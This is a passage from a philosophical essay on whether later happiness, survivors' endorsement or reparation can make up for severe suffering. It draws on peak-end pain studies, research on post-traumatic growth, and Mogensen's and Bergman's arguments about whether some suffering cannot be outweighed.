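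Other victims would need a life after death. Those who die during a horror have no time left to fit it into a meaningful life. Some survivors have the time but lack the ability, because torture that aims to destroy a personality attacks the capacities they would need to do this. Timpe and Cobb suggest that God could heal severe cognitive impairments after death, and a believer could hope for the same for these survivors. Doctors and friends can sometimes help them recover in this life, but cannot guarantee it.

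Adams's God could also guarantee the outcome for everyone. Ralph and Sam were lucky to find each other. Other soldiers in the same trenches may have died or come home without such a friendship.

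## If the sufferer later says it was worth it, does that settle the matter?

Ralph and Sam, the two soldiers in Adams's example, do not wish away what they went through in the trenches. We could treat their judgement as *evidence* that their friendship made up for the trenches, or as what *makes* this true, in which case nobody has anything left to make up for once the soldiers are content with their lives.

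A retrospective endorsement is a sufferer's later judgement that their life, including the suffering, was worth having. This judgement doesn't show that the sufferer was compensated. The being in the running example could truthfully say that its life was worth having and still be 10 below its baseline. To show that it was compensated, it would have to judge that its life was no worse than the one it would have had without the bad year, and it never lived that other life.

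### Before, during and after

Suppose someone asks the being about its bad year three times. Before the year begins, the being refuses every reward offered for going through it. During the year, it only wants the suffering to stop. Forty years later, it says it wouldn't change anything.

The later verdict may not settle the matter, even though only the older being knows both what the year was like and what came of it. The older being also has the year behind it, which can change what it prefers. Parfit's hospital patient hopes to have already had the longer operation rather than still face the shorter one, but would surely have chosen the shorter one if asked a week earlier. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that each preference can be reasonable at the time the person has it. If so, the later preference does not correct the earlier one.

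People can judge whether suffering is worth it before, during or after it, but each judgment has a weakness. Beforehand, they have to guess what the suffering will be like. During it, they know how bad it is but not what will follow, and they may be unable to think about anything else. Afterwards, they have to rely on memory, and the suffering may have changed what they care about.

### When gladness is a poor reason

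People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel later. Harman gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, so she decides to work. This seems like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. She should wait, even though if she conceives now she will love her child and be glad that she did.

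According to Harman, love need not cloud the young mother's judgement. The mother can see that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her child. She prefers it because she now loves someone she could not have loved when she made her decision, not because she has discovered anything that shows the decision was right.

Harman's more controversial example is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will probably come to love the deaf adult their child becomes and not wish for a different person. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because in her view deafness takes away more than deaf culture gives. Many advocates for deaf people reject that claim, but part of her argument does not depend on it. She also argues that a preference can become reasonable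 only once someone has a certain character.

The same is true of suffering. Harman writes that it can be unreasonable to want a terrible, life-changing experience later this year, but reasonable, after going through it, to prefer that it happened. The being may have changed so much that it cannot imagine itself without its bad year. It could then reasonably prefer its actual life, worth 30, to a life worth 40 that seems to belong to a stranger. Its gladness would therefore not show that it had reached its baseline.

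People may also be glad of either outcome. If the fourteen-year-old waits, she may have a son called Tommy in her twenties and be glad that she waited. The strength of the feeling doesn't help to show which outcome is better. Harman imagines Mary, who is only just managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would still be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of a sensible decision not to have one.

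Harman thinks later gladness is usually a sign that a choice was good, as with the paper, but that several things can undermine it. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Severe suffering often changes people and their relationships, so gladness may be weakest as evidence in such cases.

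### What loving one's life commits one to

Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, explains why people find it so hard to regret what made them who they are. Wallace defines regret, in its purest form, as an overall preference that the past had been different, and affirmation as an overall preference that it had not. Wallace argues that affirming the people we love and the projects that give our lives meaning commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist, and calls this the "affirmation dynamic". A young mother who loves her child must affirm her decision to conceive, even if it was a bad one.

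Wallace denies that affirming a decision later justifies it. He discusses Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art and later cannot regret it. Wallace thinks the decision may still have been wrong. A review, *The View From Here* (2014), gives the example of a criminal who says that going to prison was the best thing that ever happened to him. He may be right, but that doesn't justify his crime.

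The same reasoning applies to events a person did not choose. Suppose a woman's grandparents met in a refugee camp. She would not exist without the war that drove them there, so if she affirms her life, she seems committed to affirming the war. Wallace accepts that our attachments may commit us to affirming atrocities, and he calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

If loving one's life can commit someone to affirming a war, affirmation is poor evidence that anything made up for the suffering in that war. The granddaughter's happiness does nothing for the people who died in it. Even when someone affirms their own suffering, this may show only that the suffering was necessary for something they love.

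It is also doubtful that the granddaughter has to affirm the war. *Can We Intend the Past* describes Wallace's affirmation as something like a willingness to bring about the conditions that a loved person or thing required, and the granddaughter would presumably not be willing to start a war. On Wallace's definitions, nobody can both regret and affirm the same thing, but someone could do neither. She could love her life, think the war was terrible, and have no overall preference between a history with both and a history with neither. A survivor could take the same attitude to their own suffering.

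### Nietzsche and his headaches

Wallace finds some truth in Friedrich Nietzsche's idea that we can honestly affirm our lives only if we are willing to have all of world history repeat forever. Nietzsche was often ill and had blinding headaches, but he came to believe his illness had made him a deeper thinker.

In *Nietzsche's perspectives on suffering*, Janaway (2025) argues that Nietzsche thought suffering has no single value, good or bad. Janaway distinguishes two ways it might be bad. Suffering is always *phenomenally* bad, because it feels bad and we dislike it. It is *normatively* bad if we have a reason not to want it, and on Janaway's reading of Nietzsche, this depends on what else the suffering is connected to. Similarly, a vivid yellow brushstroke may improve a van Gogh and ruin a Vermeer, although it is equally yellow in both.

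Bernard Reginster, another Nietzsche scholar, gives a narrower account. He thinks Nietzsche valued overcoming resistance, which requires resistance to overcome, and Reginster counts the experience of resistance as suffering. This account suits mountaineers, who want their climbs to be hard. It fits Nietzsche's headaches less well, since he didn't seek them out as a challenge. Janaway objects that the account leaves out most of what worries pessimists, such as the suffering in hospitals and torture chambers.

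Janaway therefore extends a related account by Patrick Hassan to suffering that nobody chose. On this view, even paralysis or sexual assault could count as good in someone's life if it were a necessary part of a sequence that led to psychological growth. Janaway calls it "potentially troubling". The view goes further than Liu's account of redemption, in which later success can only make a misfortune count for less.

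The account makes it hard to explain what a person should do during the suffering. Janaway grants that the headaches surely gave Nietzsche a reason to look for remedies. But if their value depended on what followed, Nietzsche could not have known during an attack whether he had reason to want it to stop. It seems more plausible that the pain always gave him a reason to want relief, and that the growth was a separate good. Parfit read Nietzsche's remarks as claims about the good effects of something bad in itself.

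On either reading, a survivor who says their suffering was worth it because it led to growth has to be right that the growth happened. They may also need to remember accurately what the suffering was like. Psychologists have found problems with both people's reports of growth and their memories of suffering.

### How people remember pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C. This was still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. Half the students did the long trial first.

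The researchers then asked which trial the students would rather repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased at the end, 17 chose it. Most students also wrongly remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. In a second version, without the device that recorded discomfort from moment to moment, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

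Kahneman and colleagues explain this by their earlier finding that people judge a painful episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Most of the students knew which trial was longer but did not use this knowledge. The researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep their hand in the water.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the same idea on 682 outpatients. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. The patients did not know which group they were in.

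| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Discomfort as remembered afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the extended procedure remembered it as slightly less unpleasant. The difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, reasons for the procedure and test results. Procedures varied widely in length, but length had almost no relation to how much discomfort patients remembered.

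Later research supports the general pattern. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a strong correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgements of an experience and how it felt at its peak and end. The effect of duration was close to zero. But the average across all moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did, so people may remember fairly accurately how intense an experience was while neglecting how long it lasted.

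These studies mostly concern short episodes, such as a student's minute in cold water, and we can't assume that a torture survivor remembers a year in prison the same way. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the influence of the peak and end fades after several weeks, as people rely more on their general knowledge of an event. When people judge whole days, how they felt on average predicts their answers best. But if people neglect duration at all over longer periods, they will tend to underrate long suffering that ended gently, and their later judgment that it was worth it will be based on that underestimate.

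### Whether people grow as much as they think

Many people say they became stronger, wiser or closer to others after a trauma. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth, and usually measure it by asking people how much they have changed because of what happened.

Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, ran a better test, using measurements taken before and after 64 college students went through a traumatic event during a semester. The students' scores on the standard growth questionnaire had no significant relation to how much they had actually changed. But when the researchers asked them to rate how they had been at the start of the semester, the change implied by their answers matched the measured change. The students seem to have had a reasonable sense of how they had changed, but not of how much they had grown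 from the trauma.

The study had a small sample and covered only a few months, but other work raises similar doubts. In *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, Park and Sinnott (2018) assessed 83 survivors twice, a year apart, and noted that researchers had yet to show that such reports are valid. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* cites evidence that perceived growth is only weakly related to actual growth.

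*What makes a thriver?* discusses the possibility that people report growth partly to comfort themselves, but points out that they also report it after *good* experiences, when they have no distress to relieve. All of this means that a survivor's statement that the suffering made them a better person is weak evidence that it did. It doesn't show that growth after trauma never happens, and some of the students did improve.

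People also adapt to lasting changes, such as a disability, and may become happier than they expected. Someone who says "I'm fine now" may really be happy again, and that happiness counts towards making up for what they went through. But they may also have lowered their standards, and now call a life good that they would once have thought impoverished.

### Manufactured gladness

Suppose a torturer gives the being a pill after its bad year. The pill makes it say, sincerely, that the year was worth it, but changes nothing else about its next forty years. If endorsement were enough for compensation, the torturer would have compensated the being just by giving it the pill, even though the pill brought it no closer to its baseline.

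Harman has a similar example, a drug that would make someone choose badly, suffer serious harm and be delighted with every choice. Nobody should take the drug for the sake of that delight. Similarly, a patient in Parfit's hospital who has forgotten the operation may have no complaint, but still went through hours of pain.

A pill that made the being *happier* would be different. If the being's gladness added 10 units to its later years, the being would reach its baseline, and on this measure of wellbeing it wouldn't matter that the gladness came from a pill. But the extra happiness would be what compensated the being, and the same amount from any other source would do so equally well. Someone who thinks drug-induced happiness is worth little could deny that even this pill compensates the being.

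Doctors could influence a patient's later endorsement without using a drug. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if a milder ending would make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, Armitage (2025) argues that doing so without telling patients would deny them an informed choice, although telling them might spoil the effect. If endorsement settled the matter, it would be hard to explain what grounds the patient would have to object.

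### Those who cannot answer

Survivors' verdicts also leave out those who died. *An unreserved yea-saying even to suffering* (Mollison, 2024) discusses two well-known cases from the philosophy of religion: a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and dies after several days of agony, and a five-year-old who was tortured and strangled. Neither grew from the experience or could look back on it.

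These cases are a problem for Nietzsche, because Mollison reads him as asking us to affirm life as a whole without wanting any part of it to be different. Mollison replies that we cannot reliably tell which suffering is pointless. If a novice playing chess against Bobby Fischer sees no point in one of his moves, it doesn't follow that the move has none. But being unable to tell whether the child's death was pointless doesn't give us a reason to affirm it. And even if someone else found such a reason, that would not mean the child endorsed the death.

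Because some sufferers can't give a verdict, the verdicts we have are also a biased sample. Suppose a hundred soldiers go through the same battle. Thirty die, twenty are too badly damaged to reflect on their lives, and forty of the remaining fifty say they wouldn't wish it away. An interviewer would find that 80% of those who could answer endorsed the experience, but they are only 40% of the soldiers who went through it.

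### The case for believing survivors

Even if survivors misjudge their suffering, it doesn't follow that other people should overrule them. Outsiders didn't feel the suffering and don't necessarily judge it any better. In an earlier colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, doctors and nurses who watched the procedure also judged the patients' discomfort by its worst and final moments and ignored how long it lasted.

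Outsiders can also be too quick to explain away a survivor's contentment. Philosophers sometimes say that deaf people who are glad to be deaf have an "adaptive preference", meaning that they have talked themselves into liking something because they cannot escape it. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised this view, and Harman does not think these preferences are mistaken either. But some deaf advocates object to the further claim that their lives would have gone better with hearing, because it seems to treat them as inferior. Their experience of deaf life gives hearing people a reason to be less confident about that claim.

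Survivors may also have a kind of authority that does not depend on being accurate. How much a friendship matters compared with a year of misery depends partly on what someone values, and there may be no answer that is correct for everyone. If Ralph thinks his friendship with Sam was worth his suffering in the trenches, it would be strange for a historian to tell him he has weighed them wrongly.

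Survivors have the most authority when they say that their lives are worth living. They have less when they say that they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, because they are comparing their lives with one they never had. Their authority doesn't extend to whether somebody was right to make them suffer. A man who is glad of what he became in prison can still truthfully say that the court should never have convicted him.

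Anyone who defers to survivors must also believe those who say it was not worth it. Some people have successful careers and loving families after a horror and would still give up all that to have avoided what happened. If we accept Ralph's judgment about his own life, we must also accept their judgments about theirs, and Ralph cannot speak for them.

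## Is some suffering too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh?

Survivors who say that their suffering was not worth it may mean that too little good followed, or that no amount could have been enough. Philosophers who accept the threshold view think that no amount of happiness, whoever enjoys it, can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity. They can still accept that happiness can outweigh milder suffering, as when someone puts up with a long, cramped flight for a holiday.

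The philosopher Karl Popper made the stronger claim, quoted by Mogensen, that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". This applies to the cramped flight as much as to torture. His reason, in a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* reprints, was that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, whereas there is no similar call to make a happy man happier. But relieving suffering could be more urgent than adding happiness even if a large enough amount of happiness would outweigh the suffering.

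According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Clark Wolf thinks that happiness is good but does not cancel suffering in the way utilitarians usually assume. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* compares happiness and suffering to orthogonal quantities, which are at right angles to each other. For example, walking north does not undo any of the ten miles someone has already walked east.

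On Popper's and Wolf's views, the being's forty good years in the running example do not outweigh its bad year, however mild the suffering was. On the threshold view, whether they do depends on how bad the suffering was.

### A lost soul and a child in a cellar

In 1891, the American philosopher William James imagined a world in which millions of people are permanently happy on the condition that one person, far away, leads a life of lonely torture. James thought we would find it hideous to enjoy happiness that we had accepted on those terms.

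Ursula Le Guin developed the idea in her 1973 short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". Omelas is a joyful city where one child sits in a locked room, starving and covered in sores. If anyone rescued the child, the city's happiness would end that day. All the citizens eventually learn about the child and most accept the arrangement, but a few walk out of the city and never return.

Many readers sympathise with the people who leave. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld thinks that James's case supports a threshold, but Mogensen suggests that our reaction to such stories is about wrongdoing rather than value. The people who leave Omelas stop taking part in a wrong, but the child still suffers, so it is hard to see how leaving makes the world better. We could think it is wrong to use a child this way and still believe that the city's happiness outweighs the child's suffering. James's remark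 about accepting a bargain also fits this explanation.

To separate the two, Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a distant country and contributes nothing to the city's happiness, although rescuing the child would still destroy that happiness. In this version, Mogensen no longer feels that the child's suffering must end whatever the consequences. Mayerfeld, considering James's case, reports that his own reaction stays the same after a similar change.

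Magnus Vinding raises two problems with this test in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. Destroying a city might be bad for reasons other than the lost happiness, and the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst suffering possible. Vinding would rather start from an empty world and ask whether it would be better to create both the happy people and the miserable one.

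T. M. Scanlon's example of a technician trapped in a television station, which the Center for Reducing Suffering also discusses, raises a similar difficulty. The technician is in agony, and we can help only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Most people would probably interrupt it, however large the audience. But their reason might be that no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's, and they can believe that without having any view about whether the viewers' combined pleasure outweighs the agony.

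### From many mildly bad lives to one tortured life

Mogensen gives a more systematic argument for a threshold that does not rely on stories about victims. The argument is about whole lives, and its conclusion is that some are so bad that adding even one to a population makes things worse, no matter how many good lives we add with it. Mogensen shows that this conclusion follows from assumptions many people find plausible, but does not endorse it.

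Three of them concern how to rank populations:

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Separability:** adding the same lives to two populations never changes which is better.

The argument also needs two premises about good and bad lives, which I will call the torture premise and the good-lives premise:

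- **The torture premise:** some number of tortured lives is worse than *any* number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- **The good-lives premise:** however many good lives we add to a population, if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, the result is worse than adding nobody.

The proof begins by showing that a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Suppose, for contradiction, that one tortured life is at least as good as a million mildly bad lives. By separability, we can replace a million mildly bad lives with one tortured life in any population without making it worse. So two tortured lives are at least as good as two million mildly bad lives, three are at least as good as three million, and so on. If T is a tortured life, L is a mildly bad one and ≽ means "at least as good as", the first of these steps is:

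2T ≽ T + 1,000,000L ≽ 2,000,000L

If one tortured life were at least as good as a million mildly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten quadrillion mildly bad ones. The torture premise rules this out if its number is ten billion. So, by completeness, one tortured life must be worse than a million mildly bad lives. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million.

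Now take any population X and add any number of blissful lives, Y. By the good-lives premise, there is some number *n* of mildly bad lives that would make the result worse than X alone. Replacing those *n* lives with one tortured life makes things worse still. If ≻ means "better than", then:

X ≻ X + Y + *n*L ≻ X + Y + T

So X is better than X with the blissful lives and one tortured life added.

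This conclusion limits how much *other people's* happiness can outweigh. The argument starts from how good or bad each life is overall, so it leaves open whether happiness can outweigh terrible suffering in the same life. If the forty good years bring the being's life up to +30, that life is not a tortured one, however severe the bad year was.

### What it costs to reject an assumption

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the assumptions, and each option has a cost.

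| Assumption rejected | Cost |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | A population can be at least as good as a second, which is at least as good as a third, without being at least as good as the third |
| Separability | Whether it is good to add someone can depend on distant lives that nobody can affect |
| Completeness | Some populations cannot be ranked, and enough tortured lives still cannot be outweighed |
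| The torture premise | Enough mildly bad lives may be worse than ten billion lives of agony |
| The good-lives premise | Some lives are so good that they can outweigh any number of mildly bad ones |

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Mogensen argues against giving up separability by quoting Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

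Rejecting completeness is more plausible but helps less. Without completeness, the argument no longer shows that a single tortured life is too many, but it still shows that some number, perhaps ten billion, is too many. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so even ten billion tortured lives would be only one in every billion billion.

Anyone who rejects the torture premise faces what philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, though some philosophers do not find it repugnant. They could try to avoid this conclusion by saying that the tortured lives and the mildly bad ones cannot be ranked. But given the other assumptions, ending all sentient life now would still not be *worse* than letting it continue if the future would contain enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also contained.

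To reject the good-lives premise, we could measure each life with two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for more trivial goods and bads. We would compare totals by the first number and use the second only to break ties. If a very good life is (1, 0) and a mildly bad one is (0, −1), then one very good life and a million mildly bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000). This still ranks above (0, 0), the value of adding nobody. A tortured life might be (−1, 0), and two very good lives would then outweigh it.

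The good-lives premise also matters for judging how good the world is now. The United States produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and wild fish and insects are far more numerous. Mogensen suggests that many animals may have lives that fall just short of being worth living. Their numbers could make the world bad on balance if the good-lives premise is true, but the best human lives might outweigh all of theirs if it is false.

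### Would an empty future be better?

If some lives are too bad for any number of good ones to outweigh, and the future will almost certainly contain at least one life that bad, it seems better that nobody exists from now on. Mogensen considers this implication the most serious drawback of the conclusion.

Mogensen offers two partial defences. First, the threshold could be so extreme that we are unsure whether anyone's life will ever reach it. Second, a ranking of populations does not determine what we should do, because we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which population is best.

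Vinding adds that someone can accept the threshold view and also think that death, murder and violations of rights are very bad. Mogensen compares tortured lives only with good ones, which leaves open whether killing everyone would be worse than allowing some tortured lives. If humans survive, they might also reduce extreme suffering by learning to abolish it or by helping wild animals. If all sentient life disappeared, it might evolve again and suffer for hundreds of millions of years.

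These replies are strongest against the charge that people who hold the threshold view should want to kill everyone, but they do not fully answer the objection. If murder is only comparable in badness to a tortured life, enough tortured lives in the future would be worse than everyone's murder. And if the future contained one tortured life and trillions of wonderful ones, and humanity's survival would prevent no other suffering, an empty future would contain less suffering. On the threshold view, the wonderful lives could not make up for that difference.

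Vinding also questions whether extinction would be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children. Evolution may have given us a bias in favour of existence, almost no matter how much suffering it involves. But most people who object to an empty future think it would be a great loss if trillions of wonderful lives never happened, however that came about. Explaining where that belief came from does not show that it is false.

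### Seventy years of torture

Aaron Bergman, who finds most of utilitarianism convincing, argues that some suffering is too bad even for happiness in the *same* life to outweigh. Bergman first points out that total utilitarians, who rank worlds by their sum of wellbeing, need another assumption to conclude that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. They have to assume that wellbeing behaves like ordinary numbers, so that enough small goods always add up to more than any bad.

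We could measure the wellbeing in a world with two numbers, the total catastrophic suffering across people and the total balance of everything else. The world with less catastrophic suffering would be better, and the balance would only break ties. A world with no catastrophic suffering and a balance of 5 would then be better than a world with one unit of catastrophic suffering and a balance of a million. Philosophers call this ordering lexical because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

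John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences can be represented by ordinary numbers if they meet certain conditions, including *continuity*. Some utilitarians object to the threshold view by citing this theorem as proof that rational preferences can be represented this way. If bliss is better than an ordinary life and an ordinary life is better than torture, continuity requires some gamble between bliss and torture to be exactly as good as the ordinary life. Someone with a lexical ordering denies this, because they think any chance of torture makes the gamble worse than the ordinary life. Bergman is right that the theorem therefore does not refute the threshold view, though this shows only that the view is consistent.

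To argue for the view, Bergman imagines a perfectly rational egoist who knows exactly what every experience feels like and cares only about their own pleasure and suffering. The egoist will live through every life in the world, so what is best for the egoist is also what is best for the world according to a utilitarian who values only pleasure and the absence of suffering. Someone offers the egoist seventy years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by unimaginable bliss for as long as the universe lasts. Bergman would refuse and thinks the egoist would too.

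If the egoist is right to refuse, no later happiness could bring the sufferer back to their baseline, so the suffering could be neither compensated nor outweighed. But it is hard to tell whether people refuse because no amount of happiness would be enough or because they cannot imagine an amount that would be. Most people who would refuse ten billion years of bliss would probably feel just as sure about refusing a trillion, although that is a hundred times as long. We can only guess what the egoist, who would understand the difference, would choose.

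### Just below the threshold

Bergman's best argument against ordinary utilitarians concerns package deals. They have to approve of creating a being that will be boiled alive for a trillion years, as long as the same deal creates enough happy beings. Critics replied with a package deal for Bergman:

- **Option A:** seventy years of the worst torture, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
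- **Option B:** one hour less of the torture, followed by a trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives spent in suffering just below the threshold.

On the simplest version of the threshold view, option B is better because it contains less of the suffering that nothing can outweigh. Most people would find this conclusion at least as hard to accept as the deal that ordinary utilitarians must approve.

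Alexander argues in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* that the problem arises wherever the threshold lies. If the threshold is a level of intensity, we would have to let a billion people suffer just below it to spare one person from reaching it, even though this makes nobody happier.

If the threshold depends instead on the *total* amount of suffering, many smaller pains can add up to an amount that no happiness can outweigh. When the total is just below the threshold, we should prevent someone from stepping on a piece of Lego even if this deprives billions of people of great joy. Whether ice cream is worth a pinprick could also depend on whether someone broke a leg ten thousand years ago. Giving up separability has the same drawback in Mogensen's argument.

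The height of the threshold matters too. If only the worst torture is above it, people who hold the view must accept huge amounts of slightly milder agony. If a broken hip is also above it, they are close to agreeing with Popper. Bergman does not know where the threshold is, or whether a second or a nanosecond of extreme suffering would cross it.

Bergman tries to make the threshold less abrupt by suggesting that, as suffering approaches it, the happiness needed to outweigh that suffering increases without limit. The table gives an invented example with the threshold at 100.

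| Severity of suffering | Happiness needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 |
| 99.9 | 999 |
| 100 | No amount is enough |

Bergman needs a reason to think that the right-hand column increases without limit, not just that it becomes very large. The suggestion also doesn't help with option B. A finite amount of happiness could outweigh a trillion lives at 99.9, so those lives would still count for less than one life at 100.

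Bergman replies that suffering "just below" the threshold might feel radically different from suffering above it. This is hard to believe, because the causes of pain can change very gradually. Cooling scalding water by a thousandth of a degree, or getting someone out of it a thousandth of a second sooner, would surely not make a radical difference to their suffering.

Small differences in suffering also create a problem for the threshold view when happiness is at stake. Suppose one world contains suffering just below the threshold and enough happiness to outweigh it. In a second world, the suffering is very slightly worse, just enough to reach the threshold, but everyone else is a million times better off. The threshold view implies that the second world is worse, no matter how much better off everyone else is.

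A similar sequence casts doubt on Mogensen's torture premise. Imagine a long row of lives, from one that is almost worth living to a tortured one, each only slightly worse than the one before. It seems that enough people at each level would be worse than ten billion people at the next level down. But if that is true at every step, then by transitivity enough people with mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion people with tortured ones. Anyone who accepts the torture premise must therefore say that at some step, a slight worsening matters more than any increase in numbers.

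Small *risks* raise another problem. Bergman accepts that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extreme suffering matters more than any amount of happiness. But almost every choice might slightly affect that chance. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would have to work out which was less likely to lead to extreme suffering, and could consider the taste only if the risks were exactly equal.

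After discussing these objections, Bergman came closer to thinking that the claim about extreme suffering was wrong, but did not give it up. A less extreme view would avoid many of the problems. Someone could think that it takes trillions of years of bliss to outweigh one second of the worst pain. They would still give extreme suffering enormous priority in practice, without having to say that a slight increase in pain can matter more than any amount of happiness.

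### How much happiness people ask for

In a few surveys on how much happiness people would require in return for suffering, some respondents said that no amount would be enough.

In 2015, Brian Tomasik asked 99 people online how many extra years of happy life they would want in return for being burned for one minute (*A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, Reducing Suffering). Most wanted many years, and about 45% said no number would be enough.

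In an even smaller study, Rozin and Royzman (2001) asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and 13 said that no number of people receiving pleasure would change their mind. Like the reaction to Omelas, their answers may partly reflect an unwillingness to hurt someone.

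Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, avoided this problem by asking people whether a world was good, not whether they would create it. In one study, 474 Americans considered a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought that about 76% had to be happy before it was better for the world to exist than not. Participants who were asked instead how much of each person's life had to be happy gave almost the same answer, 75%.

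A second study, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. The researchers varied whether the happiness and suffering were mild or extreme.

| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% must be happy | 62% must be happy |
| Mild happiness | 82% must be happy | 65% must be happy |

These averages don't fit the threshold view. When the happiness and suffering were both extreme, participants on average thought that the world could be worth having even if 28% of its people suffered as badly as anyone can imagine. But Caviola and colleagues asked for percentages and, unlike Tomasik, did not offer an explicit option to say that no amount of happiness would be enough. Averages can also hide a minority who think this.

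Participants may have required more happiness because they imagined the suffering as more intense. So in a third study, Caviola and colleagues told 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equal in intensity. The average required share of happy people fell to 62%, and the average required share of happy time fell to 60%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Many people apparently gave equal weight to suffering and happiness of the same intensity, at least when both were mild.

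The asymmetry disappeared in another study, with 157 participants. They thought that adding one extremely happy person to a neutral world improved it about as much as adding one extremely unhappy person worsened it. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thought that some of the results seemed contradictory and offered a possible explanation, which Reinstein quotes in *Unjournal eval. of Caviola et al, 2022 "Population ethical intuitions"*. In the earlier studies, the researchers asked when a world would be *positive* overall. If they had asked when it would be *negative*, people might also have required a clear majority to be unhappy and considered worlds in between neither good nor bad, which would mean they were treating happiness and suffering alike.

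Reinstein also quotes a second, anonymous evaluator, who doubted that the answers reflected real moral beliefs, since people have no experience of choosing between populations. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

People seem to demand more happiness to outweigh suffering when they imagine creating a world. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a pilot study in which Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it. The typical answer was about 100 for every unhappy person, compared with about three in the study of falling in love and torture.

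The same essay also describes the team's finding that people care less about adding happy people as a population grows. On average, participants preferred a happy civilisation of one billion people to one of ten billion, but their preference for a smaller *unhappy* civilisation became stronger as the numbers increased. If the total value of happy lives has an upper limit and the total badness of unhappy ones does not, no amount of happiness could outweigh enough unhappy lives, even if nobody's suffering were especially severe.

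*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies Caviola and colleagues' asymmetry to life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, an international survey of how people rate their lives, and gets a negative total for the world. But this assumes that the answers from Caviola's participants measure how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If Bruers's explanation is right, those answers may show only how much happiness people want before they call a world good.

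## What can reparation restore?

Even if no amount of happiness could outweigh a year of torture, the torturer would still owe the victim something. Part of that obligation may be to make the victim better off. The rest concerns the wrong itself, and it can remain unmet no matter how happy the victim later becomes.

### A stolen bicycle and a broken arm

In economics, an indifference curve joins all the combinations of goods that a person considers equally good. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* uses these curves to restate the test of full compensation. The payment must leave the victim on at least as high a curve as they would have been on if the wrongdoer had never acted.

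The test works well for property. Suppose someone steals a commuter's $400 bicycle, and the commuter spends $30 on buses before buying another. A payment of $430, plus perhaps $20 for the nuisance, puts the commuter back on the same curve.

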